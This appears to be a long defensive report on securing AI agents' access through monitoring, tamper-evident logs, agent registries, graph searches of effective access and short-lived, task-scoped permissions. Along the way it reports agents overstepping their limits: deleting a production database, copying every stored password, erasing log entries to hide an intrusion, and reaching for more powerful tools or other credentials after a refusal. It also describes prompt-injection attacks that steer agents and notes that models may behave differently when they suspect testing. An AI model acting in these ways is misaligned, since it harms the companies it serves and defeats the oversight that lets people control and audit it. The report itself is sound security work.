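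Fishbein's data provide a rough real-world comparison. Of 16.9 million alerts that Intezer reviewed, about 73,000 involved AI. Intezer classed 94.1% of those as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02% (about 15 alerts) as real attacks. None of these attacks was a compromise caused by an organisation's own agent, and those Fishbein describes were mainly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies.

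The 5.8% is arguably the more important figure. In more than 4,000 alerts, agents or their users had exposed something without any attacker involved. One agent, for example, copied every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file because it needed a single token. About one alert in 17 therefore pointed to something worth fixing, a much higher share than in the invented company, where only harmful actions count as real.

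Intezer's figures cover only activity that triggered an alert, so an agent that used a valid credential to send a contract to the wrong person might not appear in them. AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, so a team that can handle today's volume may not be able to handle next year's.

### Reviews that come too late

Employee monitoring often relies on someone examining the evidence afterwards. Research cited by CISA puts the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days, according to Security Today (2026). That figure isn't about agents, but it shows how slowly these programmes operate compared with an agent like the one at PocketOS, which deleted the company's database in nine seconds.

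The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents can act faster than humans can monitor them, so malicious behaviour or errors may go unnoticed. At ten seconds per action, reviewing one day's work at the invented company would take about 556 hours, which would require about 70 reviewers. Most of them would be looking at actions that had already taken effect. Alarms alone can limit the harm from a slow leak, but the company has to block a fast deletion in advance.

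Access reviews can also come too late. An agent that handles 50,000 tasks a year completes about 12,500 between quarterly reviews, and it could misuse an excess permission in any of them. The reviewer may have no sensible standard to apply, either. A manager knows roughly what access an accounts clerk needs, but an agent has no job title to check its permissions against. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes reviews in regulated finance that found access grants with no role to justify them, because the access model assumed an employee with defined duties.

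Monitoring also doesn't deter agents, because they don't fear an audit as Jones might. A model may act differently when it suspects it is being tested, but a company can't rely on that. Colleagues also can't spot the warning signs that CISA describes, since an agent may go from a harmless step to a harmful one in a second.

### In some ways an agent is easier to watch

A company can record an agent's instructions, the text the model received, and each tool request and its result. It can't record what an employee was thinking when she opened a contract, or what a colleague told her in the corridor. The company can also pause an agent halfway through a task and restart it a week later, which it could hardly do with an employee. The Five Eyes agencies recommend monitoring that can trigger such pauses automatically.

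Some monitoring tools are already designed for agents. *TraceAegis* (2025) presents a system that reconstructs the order of an agent's tool calls from logs, learns which steps normally depend on which, and flags departures. In a test at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that testers had created (94.3%). Exabeam, a monitoring vendor, has also added analytics for agents' behaviour, according to *AI Agents Are Creating Insider Security Threat Blind Spots, Research Finds* (Jackson, 2026), an article sponsored by Exabeam.

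The TraceAegis result suggests that tools built for agents can monitor them well. However, the testers designed the anomalies to break the usual order of steps, and a steered agent may keep to that order while sending the right kind of document to the wrong person. A high detection rate also doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. In the invented company, raising detection from 90% to 94.3% would change the share of alarms that are real from one in 1,557 to one in 1,486.

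According to the Five Eyes agencies, complete records of agents' activity are very large because agents produce long reasoning chains and use a lot of context, and much of the material is repetitive or loosely structured. Tools may act outside the monitoring system's boundary, so the log may show that the agent called a tool but not everything the tool then did. The log may also contain copies of whatever the agent read, such as contracts or payroll data, which would make it sensitive.

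The opposing argument seems right about what a company could record. But a company that runs its agents under employees' names and keeps only ordinary access logs gets little of that benefit.

### What a useful record contains

An industry article from the Cloud Security Alliance recommends linking each meaningful action to the agent, the person or system that initiated it, the authorisation in force at the time, and the environment and policies it ran under. The record should also include the task and the details of the action. For the invoice agent, one record might contain the following.

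| Part of the record | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Agent | "collections-agent", copy 12, with the version of its model |
| Person who delegated the task | Maria Jones |
| Task | Find out why Hartley Ltd pays late |
| Action and result | Read Hartley's contract at 10:42; succeeded |
| Authority | Read access to contracts, valid from 10:40 to 10:50 |
| Environment | Live finance system, under its current access rules |
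| Material used | Hartley's overdue invoices and an email from Hartley |

If the agent opened a rival's contract instead, an investigator could see that the action didn't fit the task and that it followed an email from outside the company. An ordinary database log would show only that "collections-agent" had read a contract it was allowed to read.

The details of an action matter because permission to use a tool covers many different uses of it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that a rule that lets an agent reach a payments system doesn't determine which payments it may make. Similarly, a log that records only "payment sent" leaves out the amount and the recipient, which an investigator needs.

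Logs should list the agent and the person as separate entries. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that tokens naming both make this possible. The person's name then shows that they delegated the task, but does not prove that they approved every step.

Keeping this information together is harder when one agent passes work to another. Surapani and colleagues describe an "attribution gap", in which a request has a valid credential but no trail back to a task that a person authorised. They consider this more dangerous than a request with no valid credential, because it looks legitimate. To close the gap, the original task and its approved limits have to stay attached to the request until the final action, but agents along the way may drop or summarise them. The company also has to match records from systems that use different formats, and keep them all for as long as an investigation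 might need them.

### Keeping agents away from their own logs

A detailed log is poor evidence if the agent can edit it. Vakulov (2026), in *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems*, gives the example of a security team's compromised agent deleting every mention of one internet address from the past 24 hours of logs to hide the intrusion. An agent could also delete logs simply because someone asked it to free up disk space.

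The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to run agents without write access to logs, and to require a person to review and approve any request to delete audit records. Either measure could have protected the firewall logs in their patching scenario.

If the agent can't write to the log, other software must write it, such as the gateway that passes the agent's requests to tools. The company can still store the agent's own account of its work separately. The agencies recommend that several independent monitoring systems check agents' reports against system logs. If an agent reported reading one contract and the gateway recorded 40, the difference would trigger an alert.

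Ordinary logs are also weak, according to *Five Primitives*, because the party whose behaviour they record writes, stores and displays them. A company can reduce this problem by sending the logs to a system that a different team runs, as long as that system's administrator key is outside the agent's effective access.

The logging software can also add to each entry a short code computed from the previous entry. If somebody later changes or removes an entry, the codes no longer match, which makes tampering easier to detect unless the intruder can recompute the whole chain. To recover a deleted entry, the company needs a second copy of the log that the agent can't reach.

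## Making an inventory of agents and what each can reach

A tamper-evident log is of limited use if nobody can look up what "collections-agent" is, who is responsible for it and what the company approved it to do. That information belongs in an agent registry, an authoritative list of approved agents, their owners and their permissions. The company also has to find unlisted agents and any access it gave unintentionally.

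### What to record about each agent

*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include staff at Google, Meta and IBM, lists the basic contents of a registry: the agent's identifier and version, the identities it may run under, its owner, its risk tier and whether it is still active. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, who runs the security vendor Orchid, also wants the agent's purpose, tools, credentials, effective authority and observed behaviour. A fairly full record for the invoice agent might look like this.

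| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | "collections-agent", with a separate number for each running copy |
| Owner | Maria Jones in accounts; her deputy is Tom Reid |
| Purpose | Find out why customers pay late, and send reminders |
| Model and instructions | Name and version of the model; version 14 of the instructions |
| Host | The finance section of the company's cloud account |
| Credentials | Database certificate, expires 31 January; email token, expires daily |
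| Permitted systems and actions | Read invoices and contracts; send email to customers |
| Sub-agents | May create up to three, with read access only |
| Last use | 4 December 2026, 16:20 |
| Retirement | When the new billing system starts, or after 60 days without use |

The credentials row should list where each credential is stored, but the registry shouldn't contain the credentials themselves. Otherwise anyone who broke into the registry could use every agent's access.

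The owner should be a named person rather than a team such as finance, so that there is someone specific to call at night. Bradshaw's hypothetical purchasing agent had no named sponsor, so when the auditors found the strange orders, it was nobody's job to explain them. The owner should know what the agent is for and have the authority to switch it off.

A model's name alone is a poor guide to how an agent will behave. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains identity standards, says in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) that two agents on the same model can behave in fundamentally different ways if their instructions differ, and that existing identity frameworks cannot represent this. Tools can change too. The foundation describes research in which a tool with a harmless name, such as "random fact of the day", behaved well at first and later began to steal data.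 An inventory that lists tools without their versions would not show such a change.

The Coalition for Secure AI tells organisations to eliminate shared accounts, but it also describes a "crew" of collaborating agents that shares one service account. A company that allows this should at least give each agent in the crew its own entry in the registry.

Old versions of each record also matter. The Coalition for Secure AI says an organisation should be able to establish which agents were active in a given period and what permissions they had then. If somebody discovers in June that a contract leaked in February, a registry that shows only June's permissions won't help much.

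Many organisations would probably struggle to complete such a record. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Aembit financed, some weren't sure what identity their agents used, so they couldn't have filled in the first row. Organisations that know their agents' names may still lack owners or retirement dates for them. Haste is probably part of the reason, as identity teams told the OpenID Foundation that they get days rather than months to give an agent access to company systems.

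### Where unlisted agents leave traces

An agent that nobody registered still has to run somewhere and log in to something, so each of the places below holds part of the evidence that it exists. An identity provider is the system that handles a company's logins, and a secret store is a service that holds credentials and releases them to approved programs.

| Where to look | What to look for | What the search can miss |
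|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Accounts and applications that nobody can explain | Agents that use an employee's login |
| OAuth grants | Applications with access to mailboxes, calendars or files | Agents that use a password or an API key |
| Cloud roles | Roles that programs have used recently, and which programs | Agents that run outside the cloud |
| Secret stores | Keys for AI model services, and the programs that fetch them | Keys that people keep elsewhere |
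| Code repositories | Agent software, instruction files and keys left in code | Code that nobody uploaded |
| Tool configurations | Lists of tools and servers that an AI application may use | Tools that an agent loads while it runs |
| Employees' machines | Agent programs, browser extensions and their settings | Personal devices |

Keys for model services are a good place to start the inventory. In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation wrote that direct access to most of these services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, still required an API key. A program that fetches such a key is using a model, but it may not be an agent. For example, it might just summarise documents in a fixed sequence. Someone has to check whether the model chooses the program's steps, and what tools and credentials the program can use.

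Tool configurations give more direct evidence. Many agents connect to other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, and their settings files list the MCP servers they can use. Inspecting network traffic may not reveal all of these connections, since some switch to a streaming protocol that ordinary web filters can't inspect, according to the OpenID Foundation.

A search often finds an agent's scattered credentials but not the agent itself. Katmor gives the example of an agent that sets up new employees and so needs access to the HR system, payroll, the identity provider, the help desk's ticketing system and some internal applications. Each connection uses an OAuth token, an API key, a service account or an account borrowed from a person. The company may have approved the agent and the software used to build it without reviewing those credentials. An investigator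 would find five or more of them in different places, and would have to compare login times and machines to see that one agent uses them all.

### Why local agents are the hardest to find

Suppose Jones installs an agent on her work laptop and runs it under her own account. The identity provider then has no new account to list. If the agent works through her browser, it can use every website where she is logged in, including those that required a code from her phone that morning. It needs no OAuth grant, cloud role or key from the secret store.

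Most of the evidence is therefore on the laptop, which the company may inspect least. The OpenID Foundation says that local agents inherit access to the user's files, browser sessions and company credentials, and that people who install them for convenience unknowingly give them access to email and shared documents. It adds that some companies have no software on their machines that can monitor an agent, and that most organisations couldn't close this gap with the tools they had in March.

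Vendors have since released products for this. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization*, a product directory updated in November 2026, lists one from BeyondTrust that finds agents and MCP servers on employees' machines and distinguishes an agent's actions from its user's. In October, Aembit began offering a way to give personal agents their own identity, which is tied to the employee but can be revoked separately. The directory takes these descriptions from public sources, mainly the vendors, and marks its own lab tests of both products as pending. The products may work well, but a company should try them on a laptop where it has installed an agent itself.

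No such product will find an agent on a home computer that the company doesn't manage. Scanning also intrudes on staff, because how someone uses a personal assistant can reveal a lot about them. Flanagan asks what identifying agents implies for the people they act for, and an inventory raises that question in practice. But a scan can collect the names of agent programs, their tool lists and the locations of their credentials without reading anyone's conversations.

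The company can also give employees less reason to hide agents by making registration quick. Jones will probably let an agent use her own password if registering it takes three weeks, but she has less reason to if she can register it and get it a working account in five minutes.

### Computing effective access

The registry lists what the company approved, but an agent's effective access may be much wider. A company can determine that access with a graph search. Each agent, system, credential and role is a point in the graph, and an arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can use the second.

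1. Start with a set that contains only the agent.
2. Add every system that a member of the set can use.
3. Add every secret that a member can read, such as a key in a file.
4. Add every role that a member can take on.
5. Add every other agent that a member can call.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with the enlarged set until a complete round adds nothing.

In symbols, let S₀ be the set that contains only the agent, and let Sₖ be the set after k rounds. Then:

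**Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ {y : some x in Sₖ gives access to y}**

The search stops when Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ. It always stops, because the company has a finite number of points and every round except the last adds at least one.

Some arrows need more than one starting point. A password may work only together with a code from a phone, or a token only from the company's own network. In these cases, the search should add the system only once the set contains everything the login requires. Otherwise the search would overstate the agent's reach and make useful protections look worthless.

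The inventory should also record what each agent can do with the systems it reaches. "Customer database" is too vague an entry, because an agent that can read one record poses a different risk from one that can delete the whole database.

### Two approved systems, five within reach

Suppose the company has a second agent, "release-agent", that writes a summary of each new version of its software. The company has approved it for two systems, the code repository and the issue tracker, where staff report faults. Two years ago, a programmer left a token in a settings file in the repository.

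| Round | What the search adds | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code repository; issue tracker | The company approved both |
| 2 | A deployment token | It is in a settings file in the repository |
| 3 | Cloud hosting account | The account accepts the token |
| 4 | "Backup-operator" role; refund agent | The hosting account can take on the role and send jobs to the agent |
| 5 | Customer database; payment system | The role can overwrite the database, and the refund agent can pay customers |
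| 6 | Nothing | The search stops |

The agent can reach five systems: the repository, the issue tracker, the hosting account, the customer database and the payment system. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's own permissions would find access to two of them, both reasonable. Nobody gave an agent that writes summaries the power to pay refunds, and no single administrator would have seen all the steps that led to it, since the repository, the hosting account and the refund agent probably belong to different teams.

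The map also shows which access to remove. Removing the "backup-operator" role would protect the database but leave the payment system exposed. Revoking the token would end the agent's access to all three unapproved systems. Deleting the token from the settings file isn't enough, because a repository keeps earlier versions of its files and the agent can read those too. Before revoking the token, the company should check whether a deployment program still depends on it and, if so, give that program a new credential stored where the agent can't read it.

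Following the arrows in reverse from the payment system also produces a list of every agent that could cause a payment, which the head of finance is likely to ask for.

### How far to trust the result

The search finds what an agent could reach, including systems it may never try to access. The refund agent might also refuse a strange request from "release-agent". In this respect the result is an upper bound on what the agent would reach in practice. An upper bound is appropriate for deciding what access to remove, because a company can't rely on an agent to leave its access unused or on another agent to refuse a suspicious request.

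The result can also be too low, because the search follows only the arrows on the map. PocketOS thought its token was for managing web addresses, so its map would have had no arrow from the token to the database. A company should look up a token's permissions with the service that issued it rather than rely on the token's label. It should also draw an arrow wherever an agent can write to something that another program reads and acts on. Cline's issue-sorting agent had no permission to publish software, but it shared temporary storage with a job that did.

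Combinations of agents are easy to overlook. If an agent that can read salaries but can't send email is able to call one that can send email, salaries can leave the company, although neither agent's own permissions allow it. The Coalition for Secure AI lists this kind of chaining as a threat. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an intruder compromises a scheduling component used by a customer support agent, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. An assessment of the scheduling component alone would miss most of the damage.

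When an agent serves several people, it is unclear whose permissions should apply. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of an agent acting for a chat channel of twelve people with different levels of access. The agent could be limited to what all twelve may see, or it could have access to everything that any of them may see, and current frameworks don't settle which. Unless the company knows that its software enforces the narrower limit, the inventory should list the wider access.

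Effective access can change without anyone touching the agent. If a programmer leaves another key in the repository, "release-agent" can reach more that same day. A quarterly search would miss this for weeks, so it makes sense to search every night and report any new arrows.

### Comparing the registry with what is running

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to periodically reconcile the registry with the agents that actually exist. Suppose the company's registry lists 40 agents and its searches find 52, with 35 on both lists. The searches have then found 17 unregistered agents and failed to find 5 registered ones.

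Each of the 17 agents that appear only in the live set needs an owner who will register it, and the company should shut down any that nobody claims. The five that appear only in the registry may have finished their work, or they may be running somewhere the search didn't cover. Even the 35 matches need checking, because an agent's model, tools or permissions may have changed since somebody wrote the record. Katmor recommends comparing what the company approved with how the agent behaves.

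The agencies also advise denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in the registry. The identity provider would refuse to issue a token to an unlisted agent, and other systems would reject unlisted keys. Because an unlisted agent can't do any work, people have a strong reason to keep the registry up to date.

Enforcing this rule immediately would probably stop something important, such as an unlisted agent that prepares the monthly payroll. The company could first record which requests the rule would have refused. After at least one full month of tracking down owners, it could start refusing requests, beginning with the most sensitive systems. Even then, the rule won't stop an agent on Jones's laptop that logs in as "m.jones", because that identity is approved.

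A weekly comparison would never find short-lived sub-agents, because an agent might create 20 of them for a job and close them all within a minute. The software that creates each sub-agent should instead register it automatically, under its parent's name and with an expiry time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly say that agents shouldn't start unapproved delegation without an expiry timer and a record of who granted authority to whom.

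Agents that belong to customers and suppliers don't fit well in a company's registry either. The Coalition for Secure AI says registering them all in advance doesn't scale. It suggests checking signed, time-limited credentials with every request and giving unknown agents very little access, such as read-only access.

The coalition puts discovering and registering agents in the first phase of its plan, and automating discovery in the third. It wants organisations to extend their existing identity systems rather than build separate ones for agents. This seems sensible, because those systems already record when employees join and leave. A company can begin with a spreadsheet, but the list will be out of date within weeks if staff keep creating agents.

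### Which agents to examine first

A company that finds 17 unlisted agents can't investigate them all at once. The agencies recommend classifying agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest of these to estimate, so a first ranking of the agents could rely mainly on what each one can reach and whether the company could undo any damage it did.

| Agent | Approved systems | Systems within reach | Worst plausible harm | Can the company undo it? |
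|---|---|---|---|---|
| "release-agent" | 2 | 5 | Overwrites customer data and pays false refunds | Partly, if separate backups exist; the money may be gone |
| "collections-agent" | 3 | 3 | Emails a contract to the wrong customer | No |
| "help-agent" | 1 | 1 | Gives staff a wrong answer from the public website | Yes |

The number of systems an agent can reach is only a rough guide to its risk. An agent that can read 30 public websites matters less than one that can make a single irreversible payment. Disclosure also deserves more weight than it often gets, because a company may recover a deleted database from a backup but can't take back a contract that a rival has read. An agent that can both read confidential material and send messages outside the company should therefore rank high, even if it can't change or delete anything.

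The Coalition for Secure AI sorts agents by their capability and the sensitivity of what they use, and applies the strictest controls to those that rank high on both. A company that looked only at the two approved systems for "release-agent" might class it as internal automation with little at stake, but its effective access puts it in the top class, with agents that handle money and administer systems. Companies that assign risk tiers before running the graph search are likely to put some agents in the wrong tier.

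### When an owner leaves

An orphaned agent is one whose owner has left or changed jobs without anyone taking it over. When an employee resigns, the company will presumably close her account on her last day. If her agent uses that account, it will stop, perhaps halfway through the month-end bookkeeping. If it has its own account, it will keep running with nobody watching. An API key she created for it may keep working after her account closes, depending on the service that issued it.

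The company should therefore search the registry for Jones's name before she leaves, and either find each of her agents a new owner or retire it. It should run the same search if she transfers to the marketing department, since she may no longer understand her agents' work or have authority over it. The company should also replace any credential she could have copied. The OpenID Foundation says it must be possible to revoke an agent's identity immediately without affecting the person's account or other agents, which is another reason to give each agent its own identity.

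An agent may also keep active refresh tokens or background permissions after its work is complete, the foundation warns. Deleting the program doesn't necessarily cancel these. The Coalition for Secure AI's steps for retiring an agent are to revoke its identity and tokens, erase its private keys, deal with any sensitive data it held, and cancel any authority it passed on to others. The logs should be kept. Afterwards, somebody should try the old credentials to confirm that they fail. When Cline tried to revoke an exposed token, it deleted the wrong one, and the exposed token kept working.

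An agent that hasn't been used for a long time should probably be removed, but some legitimate agents run only once a year, for instance to prepare a tax return. The company can first suspend an idle agent by blocking its credentials while keeping its settings. The owner can restore it the same day if someone complains, and the company can delete it after a full year without complaints.

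## Limiting how much access an agent holds and for how long

Even an agent that works every day has idle access, because it rarely needs all of its permissions at once. Just-in-time access reduces idle access by ending each permission when the task that needed it ends.

### One grant from start to finish

Suppose Maria Jones asks "collections-agent" to find out why Hartley Ltd pays late. The agent can't read contracts when the task begins. It gets that permission at 10:40 and loses it at 10:50.

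The software Jones uses to set the task records who asked, what for and when. The company needs this record so that the service that grants access has a description of the task that didn't come from the agent.

The agent then has to prove which program it is. Under SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), software on the host machine checks facts about the program, such as where it is running, and gives it a short-lived certificate or token, so nobody has to put a password in the agent's settings. SPIFFE establishes only the agent's identity, so the agent still can't read anything.

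Next, the software around the agent sends the company's token service this proof of identity, along with a token showing that Jones has logged in. The service exchanges them for a new token, a procedure called OAuth token exchange. The new token can name Jones as the person whose authority is being used and the agent as the one using it. But the exchange doesn't guarantee narrower access. If Jones can read 600 contracts, the company's rules have to stop the service from giving the agent access to all 600.

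Ordinary OAuth tokens describe permissions with short labels such as "contracts.read", which would cover every contract. Rich Authorization Requests let the software ask for something more exact:

- **Action:** read
- **Resource:** Hartley's current contract
- **Recipient:** the contracts system, the only service that should accept the token
- **Time:** 10:40 to 10:50

The token service checks the request against the task and the company's rules, then issues the token. The extra precision has no effect unless the contracts system can also interpret and enforce these details.

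Anyone who copies a bearer token can use it. With proof of possession (DPoP), the token works only with a secret key that the agent's software keeps and uses to sign each request, so a thief would need both the token and the key. DPoP doesn't help when an attacker manipulates the agent into making a request, because the agent's own software then signs it.

The contracts system may pass the request to a search service, which passes it to a document store. If each service trusts the one before it, a compromised search service could request a rival's contract instead. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a signed token that carries the user's identity and the original request's purpose and chosen details through every internal step, so that each service can detect changes to them. These tokens last minutes or less and work only among systems that share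 one set of security controls.

If the agent finishes with the contract at 10:44, its software can have the token service revoke the token, which would otherwise expire at 10:50. Revocation may not take effect immediately, because a service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting it until 10:50.

Neither step removes the contract from the agent's working context. The agent could still quote it in an email at noon.

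### Which of these standards are finished

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has not yet published Transaction Tokens as an RFC, the type of numbered document it uses for its standards. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), a separate draft, applies them to agents without defining a new type of token.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | A short-lived identity for a running program | Established specification from an open-source project |
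| OAuth token exchange | A new token that can name both the person and the agent | Finished (RFC 8693) |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Exact actions and resources | Finished (RFC 9396) |
| DPoP | A link between the token and a secret key | Finished (RFC 9449) |
| Token revocation | A standard way to cancel a token early | Finished (RFC 7009) |
| Transaction Tokens | Protected details of the request at each internal step | Draft: version 11 of July 2026, awaiting a write-up |
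| Transaction Tokens For Agents | The same mechanism applied to agents | Draft of May 2026 |

Many agent tools don't yet use even the finished standards. *Agent Authenticator* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

### What a shorter lifetime changes

If a company replaces a 90-day token with a 15-minute one, it cuts the longest time a stolen copy can work by a factor of 8,640. A copy stolen at a random moment in the token's life would work for seven and a half minutes on average, instead of 45 days.

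The damage from theft will fall by less than 8,640-fold, because some damage takes very little time. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and an automated thief could copy many contracts in 15 minutes. Slower thefts would become much harder. The group that stole Drift's tokens exported data for at least ten days, and with 15-minute tokens it would have had to keep stealing new ones or find a way to renew them.

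Shortening a token's lifetime does not limit what an agent can choose to do if the agent can renew the token at will. An agent that renews a 15-minute token each time it expires will use 8,640 tokens in 90 days without ever losing access. If each token has the same scope as the last, the agent effectively has standing access.

Suppose a company's agent has an unneeded permission to delete the customer database, and this permission creates an expected loss of $1 million a year. Using tokens that expire after 15 minutes would not reduce that loss, because the agent would still have the permission during every task.

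If the token service instead grants the permission only for tasks that seem to need it, and wrongly grants it in 2% of the others, the expected loss from unneeded access falls to about $20,000. This assumes that the agent is no more likely to delete the database in those 2% of tasks than in any other. The assumption fails if a hostile message caused the wrong grant, because the same message may also contain instructions to use the permission.

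Renewal is useful if the token service decides each time whether the agent still needs the access. A six-hour job would take 24 tokens of 15 minutes each. Before issuing each one, the service could check that Jones hasn't cancelled the task and that the agent still needs everything on the list. Tulshibagwale and colleagues likewise use short-lived tokens for long-running jobs rather than one token that lasts the whole job.

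### Narrowing by task, tool, argument and data

A company can narrow an agent's access in several ways at once, such as by task and by tool. An agent working on the Hartley question gets the permissions for that task but not those for chasing other customers, and it can read contracts but not edit them.

An argument is a detail the agent fills in when it uses a tool, such as a contract number or a payee. Limits on arguments matter because an attacker often wants the agent to use a permitted tool on the wrong target. In an example from the Coalition for Secure AI, an invoice agent may use the payment service only if the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and the transaction's risk score is below 70.

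The company can also limit the data that a tool returns. To find out why Hartley pays late, the agent may need only the contract's payment terms. If the tool returns only those terms, the agent can't leak the rest of the contract, either while its token is valid or after it expires.

A series of narrow grants can still add up to broad access. An agent that gets separate permission to read each of 600 contracts, one at a time, can end up having read all of them. Surapani and colleagues list limiting this accumulation among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

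### How well task-sized permissions work

Researchers often test these limits on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office systems, where some of the material the agents read contains hostile instructions.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts a policy engine between the agent and its tools. The engine issues a separate token for each action, valid only for that action and limited by resource, stated purpose, time and number of uses. A token for a bank transfer lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The engine rejects a payee whose details appear only in untrusted text, such as a note on a transaction, but accepts one the user named.

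The researchers compared AgentCap with Progent, a 2025 system that in this test had the model itself write the policy for each task. The results below are for agents running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 45.6% | 73.6% | 81.4% |
| Progent | About the same as AgentCap | 59.6% | 68.0% |
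| AgentCap | 5.1% | 74.9% | 78.4% |

With the newer GPT-5.4, AgentCap cut the attack success rate from 33.2% to zero across 949 cases. The agent also completed seven fewer of the 97 tasks that contained no attack, a rough measure of the harm from wrongly refusing access. With GPT-4o, some attacks still worked because they only needed the agent to write a misleading reply, which a check on tools can't prevent. Others used arguments or data fields that the policy didn't protect.

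These are good results, but the test was favourable. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policies after reading the descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, but a company can't read next month's tasks when it writes its policies. They also haven't yet tested attackers who adapt to the defence. The comparison with Progent may not hold elsewhere. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared Progent with a different system and found that neither let an attack through. Agents under attack completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks with Progent, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% with the other system.

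Noyan's system has to work out the permissions for tasks it hasn't seen. A small language model reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs, and then a fixed limit for each department applies. The system left 23 of 100 office tasks without a permission they needed.

Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed, and have an average precision of at least 0.90 (about nine in ten grants are correct). No setting met both conditions. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict permissions left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, but gave 42% of tasks a permission they didn't need.

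At a company with 50,000 tasks a year, a 23% shortfall would affect 11,500 of them. If a person had to deal with each one, that would be about 46 every working day.

### Tasks whose needs nobody knows in advance

Some tests avoid this problem by using a known solution to decide what access the agent needs. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) runs an agent on seL4, a small operating-system core that enforces strict separation between programs. For each task, the agent gets only the functions that appear in AgentDojo's reference solution. That is a reasonable way to test enforcement, but a company rarely has a reference solution before the work starts.

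Another approach is to refuse vague tasks. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that permits only the operations a stated task implies. "Pay the attached bill" doesn't name a payee or an amount, so the system would block the payment until the agent submitted a fuller statement of the task. But if the bill is forged, the fuller statement may name the forger's account, so someone still has to check that statement.

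A task can also have more than one minimal set of permissions. The agent might explain the late payments by reading Hartley's contract and invoices, or by reading Hartley's emails to the accounts team. Either would be enough, and neither set contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds no standard rule for choosing between such sets. Simple risk scales don't settle the choice, since Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 operations and one that reaches 11. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

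The company could let a model choose what access the agent gets, but *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* cites a benchmark in which leading models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that tasks didn't need. It may be better to give the agent a little access at first and let it request more as it works.

### Charging the agent for the access it holds

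Parkinson and colleagues propose a system of this kind, which they call elastic least privilege. The agent permanently holds a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner, but each extra permission uses up units of a budget for as long as the agent holds it. The agent can see this usage while it plans, so it can choose a route that uses less of the budget or return a permission early. Some combinations of permissions are forbidden no matter how much of the budget is left.

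Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost is:

**Cost per minute = risk multiplier × total weight of the extra permissions held**

In their example, read permission has a weight of 1, write permission 3 and admin permission 9. The multiplier is 1.5 if the session has one of three dangerous properties and 3 if it has two. The properties are exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or send data outside. The system refuses any request that would combine all three.

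A coding agent is asked to repair a failing build in a public repository. It has already read public comments, so the session has one dangerous property. The rate for reading the code is 1.5 × 1, or 1.5 units a minute. The rate for reading and writing is 3 × (1 + 3), or 12. The agent reads for six minutes, which uses 9 units. It then requests write access, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute including the surcharge, and finishes in another six minutes. The total is 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

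The example also includes an attack in which a hostile comment contains instructions to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out and the system withdraws all of that access. The system never permits the agent to publish, because the session already combines untrusted text with sensitive data. Publishing stays blocked even after the agent loses access to the repositories, since the code may still be in its context.

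These figures come from a simulation with invented settings. A follow-up experiment by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), tested part of the idea. They added a privilege label and a cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description, then ran eight models through the 544 scenarios that Yang and colleagues had built, in which a less powerful tool is always enough. The models had no budget to stay within, so they could ignore the costs.

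With the labels, one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in 19.1% of scenarios, down from 38.4%. Much of this drop was only delay, because the agent tried each ordinary tool once, got a temporary error each time and then used the powerful one anyway. The share of scenarios it completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 21.5%. Adding instructions to prefer the least privilege and to retry failed tools raised that share to 51.1%. Even with the best combination of measures, five of the eight models completed less than a third of scenarios without a powerful tool.

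Visible costs are therefore easy to add to enforcement, but they can't replace it. No one has yet tested whether an enforced budget would further improve agents' choices.

### Refusals, old systems and manipulated requests

Just-in-time access produces more refusals than standing access, and agents don't always respond to them well. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 chose a needlessly powerful tool in 5 scenarios before any ordinary tool had failed, in 13 after one had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. An expired token could well have a similar effect. The agent at PocketOS started looking for another credential after a mismatch. A refusal should therefore include the reason and how the agent can renew its access or ask for help.

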